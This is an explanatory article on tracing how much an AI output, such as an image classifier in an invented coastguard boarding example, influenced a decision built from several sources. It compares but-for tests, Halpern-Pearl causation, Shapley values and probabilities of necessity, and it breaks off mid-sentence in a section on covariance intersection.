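# Tracing how much one AI output shaped a decision made from many sources

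## Decisions that combine an AI output with other sources

Decision-makers usually receive an AI model's output alongside other information. A coastguard officer deciding whether to stop a ship may have a computer's classification of a drone photograph, a radar track and an intelligence analyst's report. If the boarding goes badly, an investigator will want to know how much the classification influenced the decision. Anyone investigating the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 faces the same problem. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts press reports that blame the strike on a combination of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

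Each source used in a decision, whether a model, a sensor or a person, is a *component* of that decision. A component's *influence* is how much the decision would have differed if the component's output had been different or absent. Investigators can rarely determine influence from the evidence they start with. A list of inputs doesn't show how much each one mattered, and the decision-maker recalls what mattered only after learning the outcome, which can distort the recollection.

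Some rules already depend on how much an AI output influences a decision, but the terms used in the two examples here don't quantify that influence. The US Office of Management and Budget treats a government AI system as "high impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security put 35 of its law-enforcement uses in that category for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The European Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision about the applicant. The court relied on a description of lenders as drawing "strongly" on the score, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023).

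### Presence, influence and responsibility

Whether an AI output was present, whether it changed the decision, and who should answer for the result are three separate questions, though they are often conflated. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023), a study of decisions that people and machines share, opens with a case that shows the difference. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry later found that the bank's risk systems had issued a warning and that the bank had failed to act on it. The warning apparently changed nothing the bank did, but it mattered a good deal to who answered for the loss, because the chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned over the failure to respond.

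Statisticians make a similar distinction between presence and influence. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Ordinary evidence can establish whether one of them, Juanita, took the drug, or at least how probable it is that she did. It is harder to determine whether the drug caused her diabetes, because even when everyone agrees that she took it and fell ill, the relation between the two facts is uncertain. An investigator with a perfect log of the boarding has the same problem. The log records the classifier's output and the order to board, but not whether the output influenced the order.

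Douer and Meyer distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties that someone holds, from *causal responsibility*, the part of an outcome due to someone's contribution, and both from moral responsibility and legal liability. Assurances that a human remains in charge usually concern role responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Humans could hold that role however much the software had settled before they came to decide. Douer and Meyer warn that a person in that position can end up as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's fault after contributing very little to the outcome.

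### Where an AI component enters

Douer and Meyer break a decision into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An AI component can enter at any stage, and where it enters affects what an investigator can hope to find.

At sea, an AI output often enters the decision early, when software detects objects. *How the Coast Guard is making sense of data* (Murray, 2025) describes computer-vision software that picks out vessels, reads their markings and spots people in the water. Drones carrying such software have flown from US Coast Guard cutters. The software can run on the drone itself, which saves time and bandwidth because the data doesn't have to be transmitted first. But the officer may then receive a detection without the footage behind it, and nobody can check the detection later unless someone keeps the footage.

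Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a system that ranks potential targets by priority affects which ones the user looks at in the first place. This influence is easy to miss because a ship near the bottom of the list, for example, may never get a second look, and there may then be no decision about it to investigate. If a ship is near the top, it gets radar time and an analyst's attention, so the other evidence about it exists partly because of the ranking.

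Software can also condense the sources that people would otherwise read. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe military systems that combine sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, chat messages and social media feeds in one continuously updated store, then generate information for each user's job. They cite a US Army corps that used one such system, Maven, to do targeting work with 20 people that had occupied 2,000 in 2003. With fewer people doing the work, fewer will have read the underlying reports and could say afterwards what a summary left out, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco don't raise this when they make the comparison.

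The AI output closest to the decision itself is a recommended action. *Beyond Targeting* gives the example of a tool that shows an artillery officer the likely threats, an order of priority and the units best placed to engage. Blanchard and Bruun stress that such advice causes indirect harm, because a false identification hurts someone only if a human accepts it and acts. Tracing is easier when the machine acts on its own. Douer and Meyer put the driver's share in the outcome at zero when a car brakes by itself. The US Patriot missile system can work either way. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without the operator, so an investigator would need to know which mode was in use.

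### Fusion, provenance and counterfactuals

*Fusion* is the combining of several sources into one estimate or picture. Castanedo (2013), in *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques*, notes that some writers use "data fusion" for raw sensor data and "information fusion" for data that has already had some processing, though most use the terms interchangeably. *NavEYE* (2026) describes a maritime system that fuses sources by formula. The system first matches signals from ships' identification transponders to radar echoes, then merges each matched pair into one track. It uses weights that depend on distance when both sources are available, and a method that discounts older data when they are not. Finally, it links the track to an object in the camera image. The US Coast Guard's fusion tool, Minotaur, has long run on aircraft, and Murray reports that the service is extending it to cutters so that ships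 and aircraft share one picture.

When a formula combines the sources, an engineer can inspect its weights. A neural network also has weights, but they seldom mean anything to a reader, and an officer who combines the sources mentally leaves none to inspect. An investigator can still ask for *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. For the drone photograph, that would include the camera, the time, any cropping or enhancement, and the version of the classifier that processed it. Provenance can establish that the classifier's output went into the fused picture, but not that the order would have been different without it.

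That last claim is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Courts usually apply it as the *but-for test*, under which an input is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) illustrates the test with Anders, a man who develops myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a vaccination. The vaccine caused his illness if and only if he would have stayed well without it. Nobody can observe Anders unvaccinated over those same weeks, or the officer on the same night with the classifier switched off, so any answer has to come from a model of how the outcome arises or from similar cases.

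### One decision and the average of many

The evidence usually consists of similar cases, which answer a slightly different question. In the Lipitor suit, the plaintiffs had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that the first claim failed for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams but remained arguable at 80. It also rejected the second claim for the two women whose cases it examined closely.

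More data would not necessarily have closed the gap. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) describes a hypothetical randomised trial in which a medicine raises the share of schoolchildren in good health from one third to two thirds. If the medicine never harms anyone, half of the healthy treated children would have been healthy without it, so the probability that it caused a given healthy treated child's good health is 50%. But if the medicine makes the naturally healthy third ill and cures everyone else, that probability is 100%. The average effect is the same in both cases, so a larger trial could not distinguish them.

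The same problem arises when measuring how an AI tool affects boarding decisions in general. Suppose a properly randomised comparison shows that officers board twice as often when the classifier flags a ship. That is good evidence that the classifier has influence, but the probability that it changed the decision on one particular night could still fall anywhere in a wide range. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) therefore defines a cause separately for each individual. A variable *V* is a cause of *W* for an individual if two different settings of *V* would give that individual two different values of *W*. Here the individual is one night at sea, *V* is the classifier's output and *W* is the order to board or not.

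Douer and Meyer build the distinction into their measures. For a long run of decisions they define the human share as

H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

where *Z* is the action taken, *Y* is everything the system produced, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If knowing the system's outputs leaves the action as uncertain as before, the ratio is 1 and the human contributed everything. If the outputs determine the action completely, it is 0. The calculation needs the frequencies of many past decisions, gathered while neither the people nor the system were changing much, and a single event has no frequencies.

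For a single event, the influence of each source can be measured by comparing probabilities. In one worked example, 20% of the objects that come past are real signals, and an alarm sounds for 69% of real signals and 7% of the rest. When the alarm sounds, that information alone puts the chance of a real signal at 72%. The operator's own observation alone puts it at 1%, and correctly combining the two gives 8%. Because 8% is much closer to the operator's figure than to the alarm's, the measure attributes 79% of the combined estimate to the operator. It also rates ignoring the alarm as entirely reasonable, even though the signal in the example turns out to be real. However, the measure assumes that the operator combines the evidence perfectly, so it gives the influence the alarm should have had. A real operator may have given the alarm far more weight, or none.

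### The boarding example

A small invented case can illustrate such calculations using Bayes' theorem, a rule from probability theory that intelligence analysts have tried on their own problems. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* gives the rule as R = P × L, where R is the revised odds on a hypothesis, P is the prior odds, and L is the *likelihood ratio* of the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Douer and Meyer's alarm, which sounds for 69% of real signals and 7% of everything else, has a ratio of about 10. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* recommends the rule for strategic warning, where the hypothesis is that an attack is imminent, and proposes to test it on past crises using only the evidence available before anyone knew the outcome. An investigator of a boarding must also limit the evidence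 in this way.

The officer in the example boards a ship if the odds that it is smuggling are at least 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. Before any evidence about this ship comes in, the odds are 1 to 10. Three components then report:

| Component | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Image classifier (the AI component) | 8 |
| Radar track | 5 |
| Analyst's report | 5 |

A ratio of 8 means that the classifier gives this output eight times as often for smuggling ships as for innocent ones. An absent input counts as a ratio of 1, since multiplying by 1 leaves the odds where they were. The ratios multiply only if the components are independent, in the sense that among smuggling ships a hit from one makes a hit from another no more likely, and the same holds among innocent ships. If they are, then

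(1/10) × 8 × 5 × 5 = 20

The odds are 20 to 1, or about 95%, and the officer boards.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

In the example, we know the officer's rule and all the numbers, so we can use formal theory to calculate exactly what decision a different classifier output would have led to. We can also divide the credit for the decision among the components, for instance with Shapley values, which average what each component adds over every order of adding them. Real officers rarely write down a threshold or a ratio, so the other kinds of evidence mostly serve to supply the rule and numbers that the theory needs.

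Where software did part of the work, engineers can rerun the recorded steps with one of them changed, a procedure known as *replay*. This comes closest to observing a counterfactual directly, but it only works up to the point where a person takes over. Researchers can study the human part through experiments. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for example, reveals information to participants in stages to separate the effect of an AI prediction from the effect of its explanation. Such experiments show how people tend to respond, but the officer that night may have responded differently.

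System logs, provenance records and analysts' sourcing rules mainly help establish what was on the screen, when it arrived, and whether the analyst's report drew on the same photograph as the classifier. Past accident and incident investigations show how closely people's memories of a decision match what the machines recorded. Studies of deployed systems cover whole campaigns. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Because that finding is about a programme of strikes, it cannot settle what happened in any one strike.

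Criminal courts require proof of causal responsibility beyond reasonable doubt. In civil cases, as Douer and Meyer explain, it is generally enough that causation is more probable than not, and the claimant recovers either all of the damages or none. Some courts instead divide the damages in proportion to each party's contribution, which requires estimating those contributions.

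## Formal tests of whether one input changed a decision

The table below gives the odds of smuggling for each combination of inputs in the boarding example, and whether the officer, who boards at odds of 3 to 1 or more, would have boarded.

| Inputs present | Odds of smuggling | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 1 | Don't board |
| Classifier only | 0.8 to 1 | Don't board |
| Radar only, or analyst only | 0.5 to 1 | Don't board |
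| Radar and analyst | 2.5 to 1 | Don't board |
| Classifier and either of the others | 4 to 1 | Board |
| All three | 20 to 1 | Board |

Most of the tests below need nothing beyond this table, yet they disagree about how much the radar track and the analyst's report mattered.

### The but-for test

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) states the but-for test formally. An input X with the value x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome. For now, x′ means that the input is absent.

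Without the classifier, the odds are 2.5 to 1 and the officer doesn't board. Without the radar track, they are 4 to 1 and the officer still boards, and the same is true without the analyst's report. So only the classifier passes the test. Its flag alone would not have led to the boarding, because it leaves the odds at 0.8 to 1. An input that passes the test was necessary in the circumstances, but it may have been far from sufficient.

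Removing either the radar or the analyst alone would not have changed the decision, but without both, the odds would have been 0.8 to 1 and the officer would have left the ship alone. An investigator who only removed one input at a time would wrongly conclude that the two together made no difference. This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several inputs are each enough, so removing any one changes nothing. Here the radar and the analyst are each enough once the classifier has flagged the ship. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down, so neither passes the but-for test.

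### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 that handles such cases. It relies on a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. In the boarding model, C, R and A equal 1 if the classifier, radar and analyst report a hit and 0 if they are absent, and B equals 1 if the officer boards. The table above reduces to one equation:

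B = C and (R or A)

Under the 2001 definition, the radar hit caused the boarding if three conditions hold:

1. The radar hit and the boarding both happened.
2. There is a *contingency*, a setting of some of the other variables, under which the boarding depends on the radar hit. Removing the hit must prevent the boarding, and restoring it must bring the boarding back. The boarding must also survive if any of the variables outside the contingency return to the values they had that night.
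3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "the radar hit and the officer's sneeze" would count as a cause.

In the contingency where the analyst's report is absent, the odds are 4 to 1 with the radar hit and 0.8 to 1 without it, so the boarding depends on the radar hit, which makes it a cause. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the analyst's report is also a cause. The classifier needs no contingency because it is a but-for cause, and every but-for cause counts as a cause under all versions of the definition.

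Allowing any contingency proved too permissive. In one counterexample, A loads B's gun but B doesn't shoot, while C loads and fires another gun and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the second condition in 2005, and Halpern tightened it again in 2015. The 2015 version allows an investigator to hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. If the investigator removes the radar hit, the analyst's report therefore stays in place and the officer still boards, so the radar hit alone is no longer a cause. Removing both prevents the boarding, so the pair is a cause and each is "part of a cause".

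The 2015 version deals well with inputs that arrive at different times. Suppose the officer ordered the boarding as soon as the classifier and the radar had reported, and the analyst's report came ten minutes later, too late to influence the order. Without the radar hit, the officer would have waited for the report and then boarded, so the radar fails the but-for test. Halpern discusses the same structure with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

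The solution is to add variables for the steps in between. The boarding model would need one for an order given after the radar hit and another for an order given only after the analyst's report. On the night, the officer gave the early order and never gave the late one. If we hold the late order at "not given" and remove the radar hit, no boarding occurs, so the radar hit is a cause. The late report is not a cause, or even part of one. An investigator who leaves the times out of the model will treat the two inputs equally.

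This reasoning involves an odd hypothetical in which the radar hit is missing and the officer inexplicably fails to give the late order. Halpern concedes that he can't prove any version of the definition correct, only show that it is useful. His review *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also covers a refinement that accounts for how normal each hypothetical is. This refinement brings the definition closer to people's causal judgments, but an investigator then has to decide what counts as normal for an officer at sea.

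### Degree of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing under these definitions. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. An input's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that input. An input that isn't a cause gets 0. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each voter has degree 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

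The classifier's flag has a degree of 1 because it is decisive without any other change. The radar hit has a degree of 1/2 because it becomes decisive after one other change, removing the analyst's report. The analyst's report also has a degree of 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess how well a system tolerates faults, which is probably the most natural way to read the numbers. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. If the classifier had missed the ship, that alone would have changed the decision. A missing radar track would have changed the decision only if something else had also been missing.

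"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" separates degree of responsibility from degree of blame, which depends on what someone had reason to believe before acting. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

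Counting changes is a crude way to measure influence. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players get a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. Douer and Meyer argue in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) that the measure is of limited use to system designers because it covers one known set of actions and leaves out probability. They offer the entropy-based measure described earlier instead. This matters less to an investigator, who has one known set of actions to explain.

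### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a yes-or-no decision, the calculation adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and credits whichever input tips the decision in each order.

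| Order | Odds after each input | Input that tips the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, radar, analyst | 0.8, 4, 20 | Radar |
| Classifier, analyst, radar | 0.8, 4, 20 | Analyst |
| Radar, classifier, analyst | 0.5, 4, 20 | Classifier |
| Radar, analyst, classifier | 0.5, 2.5, 20 | Classifier |
| Analyst, classifier, radar | 0.5, 4, 20 | Classifier |
| Analyst, radar, classifier | 0.5, 2.5, 20 | Classifier |

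The classifier tips four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. The radar and the analyst each tip one and get 1/6. The general formula for input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The *value function* v equals 1 if the officer boards with the inputs in the set and 0 if not. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

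The Shapley values always sum to 1 because exactly one input tips the decision in each order, so they divide one whole decision among the inputs. The degrees of responsibility sum to 2, but that total has no meaning because each degree is calculated separately. The degree of responsibility suits an investigator who wants to know how close the radar hit came to being decisive, while Shapley values suit someone who has to split something among the sources, such as credit or the cost of a mistake. A degree of 1 always means that the input was decisive, whereas a Shapley value of 2/3 could belong to an input that was decisive or to one that wasn't, as the examples below show.

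### The probability of necessity

So far the officer's rule has been known. When it isn't, an investigator can still try to estimate the probability that an input was a but-for cause. Pearl calls this the *probability of necessity*, or PN. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as

PN = P(y would not have occurred without x | x and y both occurred)

Here x is the officer seeing the classifier's flag and y is the boarding. If the rule is known, PN is 1 for the classifier and 0 for each of the other inputs. If the rule is unknown, data from similar nights can only put bounds on PN.

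Suppose that a coastguard service runs a trial on flagged ships and hides the flag from the officer in a random half of cases. Officers board 60% of the ships when they see the flag and 30% when they don't. Write P(y | x) for the first rate and P(y | x′) for the second. With random assignment, Tian and Pearl's lower bound on PN is

[P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x)

which here is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%. The upper bound is the smaller of P(y | x) and 1 − P(y | x′), divided by P(y | x). That comes to 100%. So the flag made the difference in somewhere between half and all of the boardings that followed it.

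The range depends on the actual rates as well as their ratio. If officers boarded 90% of ships with the flag and 45% without it, the flag would still double the rate, but PN would lie between 50% and 61%. If seeing a flag never makes an officer less willing to board, an assumption called *monotonicity*, PN equals the lower bound. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because an officer who sees a flag might hold off and call for a second vessel.

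On ordinary patrols, officers may decide for themselves whether to open the classifier's display, and those who do may already be suspicious. Tian and Pearl show that combining records of ordinary practice with a trial can yield much tighter bounds than either source alone. The lower bound becomes

[P(y) − P(y if nobody saw the flag)] / P(x, y)

unless that is negative, in which case it is 0. P(y) and P(x, y) come from ordinary patrols, and the remaining term comes from the trial.

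Tian and Pearl demonstrate the gain with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 who don't get it. The trial's excess risk suggests a PN of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, however, 2 of every 1,000 people who choose the drug die, against 28 of every 1,000 who avoid it. With equal numbers choosing and avoiding it, the lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, which means that everyone who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. The bound is this high because the terminal patients, who would have died anyway, all avoided the drug when given a choice. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and real data would seldom give such a clean answer.

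For boardings, the equivalent data would be a trial that withholds the flag, together with logs from ordinary patrols of who saw it. Both would have to cover the same sort of officers and the same version of the software. PN would also apply to all the nights on which an officer saw a flag and boarded. To get closer to the night in question, an investigator could use only nights when the radar and the analyst had also reported hits, but there might be very few of them.

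### What "removing" an input means

So far, removing an input has meant treating it as absent, which leaves the odds unchanged. But the radar might have produced a different reading instead of none. Researchers who explain the predictions of machine-learning models must also choose what replaces a removed input, and they call the replacement value a *baseline*. Tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

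The boarding example shows how much can depend on this choice. One alternative baseline is a reversed report, evidence that the ship is innocent, with a ratio of 1/2. Another is a typical report. If the patrol visits only ships that software has already ranked as suspicious, the typical output might be a weak hit with a ratio of 2. Using each baseline for all three inputs gives these results, with the figures in the order classifier, radar, analyst:

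| Baseline | But-for causes | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent (ratio 1) | Classifier | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Reversed (ratio 1/2) | All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Typical (ratio 2) | None | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The night and the officer are the same in every row. With a reversed radar reading, the odds fall to (1/10) × 8 × 1/2 × 5 = 2, and the officer doesn't board. The radar track, which made no difference under the first baseline, now changes the decision. With a typical classifier output, the odds are (1/10) × 2 × 5 × 5 = 5, and the officer still boards.

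The Halpern-Pearl definition has the same problem, because whoever builds the model has to decide which values each variable can take. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. Halpern doubts that B's status as a cause should depend on what A could have dumped.

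Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, choose a baseline close to the reversed one. They assume that agents outside the group under consideration do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The probability of a crash is therefore 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. Averaging over the two orders gives the first vehicle

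1/2 × (0.6 − 0.12) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second 0.24. The first vehicle gets more because it had a better chance of stopping. The shares sum to 0.88 because a 12% risk of a crash would have remained whatever the vehicles did. This baseline makes sense for agents that ought to have prevented something. It fits a radar less well, since a radar has no duty to report that ships are innocent.

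Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, make the comparison explicit. They measure the blameworthiness of an action a against a stated reference action a′:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

In their main application, a means letting an AI make decisions and pass uncertain cases to a person, and a′ means leaving every decision to people. A particular bad outcome counts as avoidable if it would not have happened with people alone. If the boarded ship turned out innocent, the boarding would be avoidable, since the officer would have stayed at 2.5 to 1 without the classifier.

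The right baseline seems to depend on why someone is asking. A service deciding whether to keep using the classifier should compare it with no classifier. Someone asking whether a classifier error caused a wrongful boarding should compare the actual output with what a correct classifier would have given, presumably a ratio below 1 for an innocent ship. The typical baseline suits someone asking what was unusual about the night.

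### Objections to Shapley values as a measure of cause

In the table of baselines, the Shapley values are the same in the first and last rows, although the classifier was necessary but not sufficient in the first and sufficient but not necessary in the last. A report that gave the classifier "two thirds of the influence" would therefore not tell readers whether the officer would have boarded without it. The classifier's degree of responsibility does differ between the two cases, at 1 in the first row and 1/2 in the last. But all three inputs score 1/2 in the last row, although the classifier was enough for the decision on its own and the other two were enough only together. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) discusses a database example with this structure and treats the equal scores as a fault in the measure.

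They also criticise the Shapley value itself. The usual argument for it is that it is the only way to divide a total that meets four conditions:

- Inputs that contribute equally get equal shares.
- An input that never contributes gets nothing.
- The shares sum to the total.
- If two games are added together, each input's shares add up too.

Bienvenu and colleagues argue that only the first two are clearly desirable when the outcome is a yes or a no. Adding two yes-or-no games can produce a total of 2, which isn't a possible value for a yes-or-no game. And a total fixed at 1 doesn't reflect anything about the decision, since it is the same whether an officer boards at 3 to 1 or at 1,000 to 1.

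Their alternative is to list the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to produce the outcome, and to score each input by the number and size of the sets it belongs to. With absent inputs as the baseline, there are two such sets: the classifier with the radar, and the classifier with the analyst. The radar and the analyst are in one set each, and the classifier is in both. They prove that every score of this kind is the Shapley value of some other game, so their objection is to the 0-or-1 value function, not to Shapley values in general.

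Changing the value function can change the answer a great deal. If v is the logarithm of the odds instead of the decision, the contributions add, and each input's contribution is the logarithm of its own ratio. The classifier then gets 39% of the total and the other two inputs get 30% each. These percentages measure how much each input added to the officer's certainty, while the 2/3 measures how often the classifier would have carried the officer over the threshold.

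An input can have a Shapley value of zero and still have influenced the decision. *Null importance* (2026) shows that an input's contributions to different sets of inputs can cancel when averaged. Suppose an officer boards a vessel if exactly one of two sensors reports a hit, but not if both do, because two hits together are typical of a harmless ferry. When both report hits, each report contributes 1 if it is added first and -1 if it is added second, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Yet removing either report would lead the officer to board.

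Negative values can mislead too. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a medical measurement that depends both on the condition being predicted and on whether the patient ate a carbohydrate-rich breakfast. The breakfast gets a negative Shapley value as a predictor of the condition because it offers another explanation for a high reading, although one such breakfast is unlikely to have protected the patient's health. Similarly, a record of rough seas might lower the estimated odds of smuggling only because waves clutter the radar.

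Qi and colleagues object that Shapley-based methods assign blame to whoever contributes most, which can conflict with people's sense of who was responsible. That is a good reason not to treat the shares as blame, but it doesn't count against using them to measure contribution. Mu and Najib defend their own Shapley-based scheme as interpretable and consistent, since an agent's share never falls when its influence rises, but they don't offer it as a definitive account of responsibility.

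A more general defence is that every attribution method depends on choices like these. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach this conclusion in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting a method's assumptions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes little sense until someone has specified the value function and the baseline. This is a reasonable answer for a technical report, but it leaves an investigator with several defensible numbers for the same boarding. They also warn that most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions that people rarely state. The boarding calculations avoid this problem because the example stipulates the officer's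 rule.

### The officer's actual rule

Chockler and Halpern assume that the structural equations are known, and say that the equations for a given problem are typically obvious. That is true of an election, where the law fixes how votes produce a winner, but nobody can stipulate the rule by which a real officer weighs a photograph against a radar track.

Small errors in the assumed rule can change the results above. If the officer's real threshold was 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, any two inputs would have been enough, and none would have been a but-for cause. If it was 5 to 1, the officer would have needed all three, and each would have been a but-for cause. The classifier is the only but-for cause if the threshold was above 2.5 to 1 but no higher than 4 to 1 (a probability between about 71% and 80%). Few people could say afterwards that their threshold was in that range.

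The officer may not have used the stated ratios either. An officer who ignored the classifier but trusted the analyst enough to give the report a ratio of 10 would have reached 5 to 1 and boarded, and the classifier would have had no influence. All of these officers would have given the same order on the same evidence, so we can't tell from the order which rule the real officer followed.

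## Inputs that repeat or depend on one another

The boarding calculations so far have treated the officer's sources as independent. Suppose the officer also has a language model's summary of the night's intelligence. The classifier's finding was part of the material that went into the summary, and the summary merely restates it. The officer doesn't realise this, takes the summary for a separate source and gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds then become

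(1/10) × 8 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 80

This mistake is *double counting*, which means treating two inputs as independent when one repeats or derives from the other. The correct ratio for the summary compares how probable its text is for smuggling ships and for innocent ones, counting only ships the classifier has already flagged. If the language model repeats every flag, the text is certain to appear for both kinds of ship, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should have stayed at 20 to 1.

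The officer would have boarded at 20 to 1 anyway, so the mistake did no harm that night. Without the radar track and the analyst's report, the classifier's flag alone would have given odds of only 0.8 to 1. Counting the summary as separate evidence, though it came from the same photograph, would have raised the odds to 3.2 to 1, and the officer would have boarded.

Double counting also distorts the tests of influence:

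| Inputs removed | Odds of smuggling | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 to 1 | Board |
| Summary only | 20 to 1 | Board |
| Classifier only | 10 to 1 | Board |
| Classifier and summary | 2.5 to 1 | Don't board |

Without the classifier's flag, the summary would have had nothing to restate and the officer would have left the ship alone, so the classifier was decisive. An investigator who removes only the classifier's output will conclude that it made no difference, because the investigator's structural causal model lacks the equation S = C, where S equals 1 if the summary reports a hit. With that equation included, setting C to 0 also sets S to 0, and the ordinary but-for test gives the right answer.

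Shapley values have a similar problem. If the investigator treats the summary as a separate input, the classifier's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the summary gets 1/6. Paraphrasing the classifier's output appears to make the classifier less influential.

### How data returns through a network

Engineers who combine sensor data have studied this problem for decades. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that two streams of measurements may be correlated because they share random disturbances, because they rely on the same map or prior estimate, or because one already contains measurements from the other.

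*State Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two estimators, A and B, start with copies of the same estimate. Its *variance*, the expected squared error, is 1. A sends its estimate to B, which treats it as independent and combines it with its own, halving the calculated variance. B sends the result back, A likewise combines it with its own estimate, and A's calculated variance drops to 1/3. Further exchanges reduce it to 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13, approaching zero. The true variance is still 1 because nobody has taken a new measurement. *State Estimation* compares this to a rumour that becomes "true" through repetition. Intelligence agencies call a similar loop circular reporting.

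False confidence also reduces the influence of sources that add new information. Suppose a new measurement with a variance of 1 reaches B after the fifth exchange. The standard formula weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the new measurement gets a weight of 1/14 instead of the correct 1/2.

Engineers can detect the problem by comparing a system's predicted errors with its actual errors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends treating a persistent mismatch as a sign of an overlooked correlation, timing error or fault in the noise model. To establish that two sources are correlated, engineers need the errors of both at the same moments. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives an example in which some of two sources' errors are 90% correlated, even though their largest errors lie in perpendicular directions, which might suggest that the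 sources are unrelated. Separate accuracy records for the radar and the classifier would therefore not show whether they tend to fail together.

### Covariance intersection

If engineers know exactly what two estimates have in common, they can subtract it. In the boarding example, that means dividing the odds of 80 by the 4 that the summary wrongly contributed. Often they don't know, and then they can use *covariance intersection*, which combines two estimates safely whatever the correlation between them. Its formulas are

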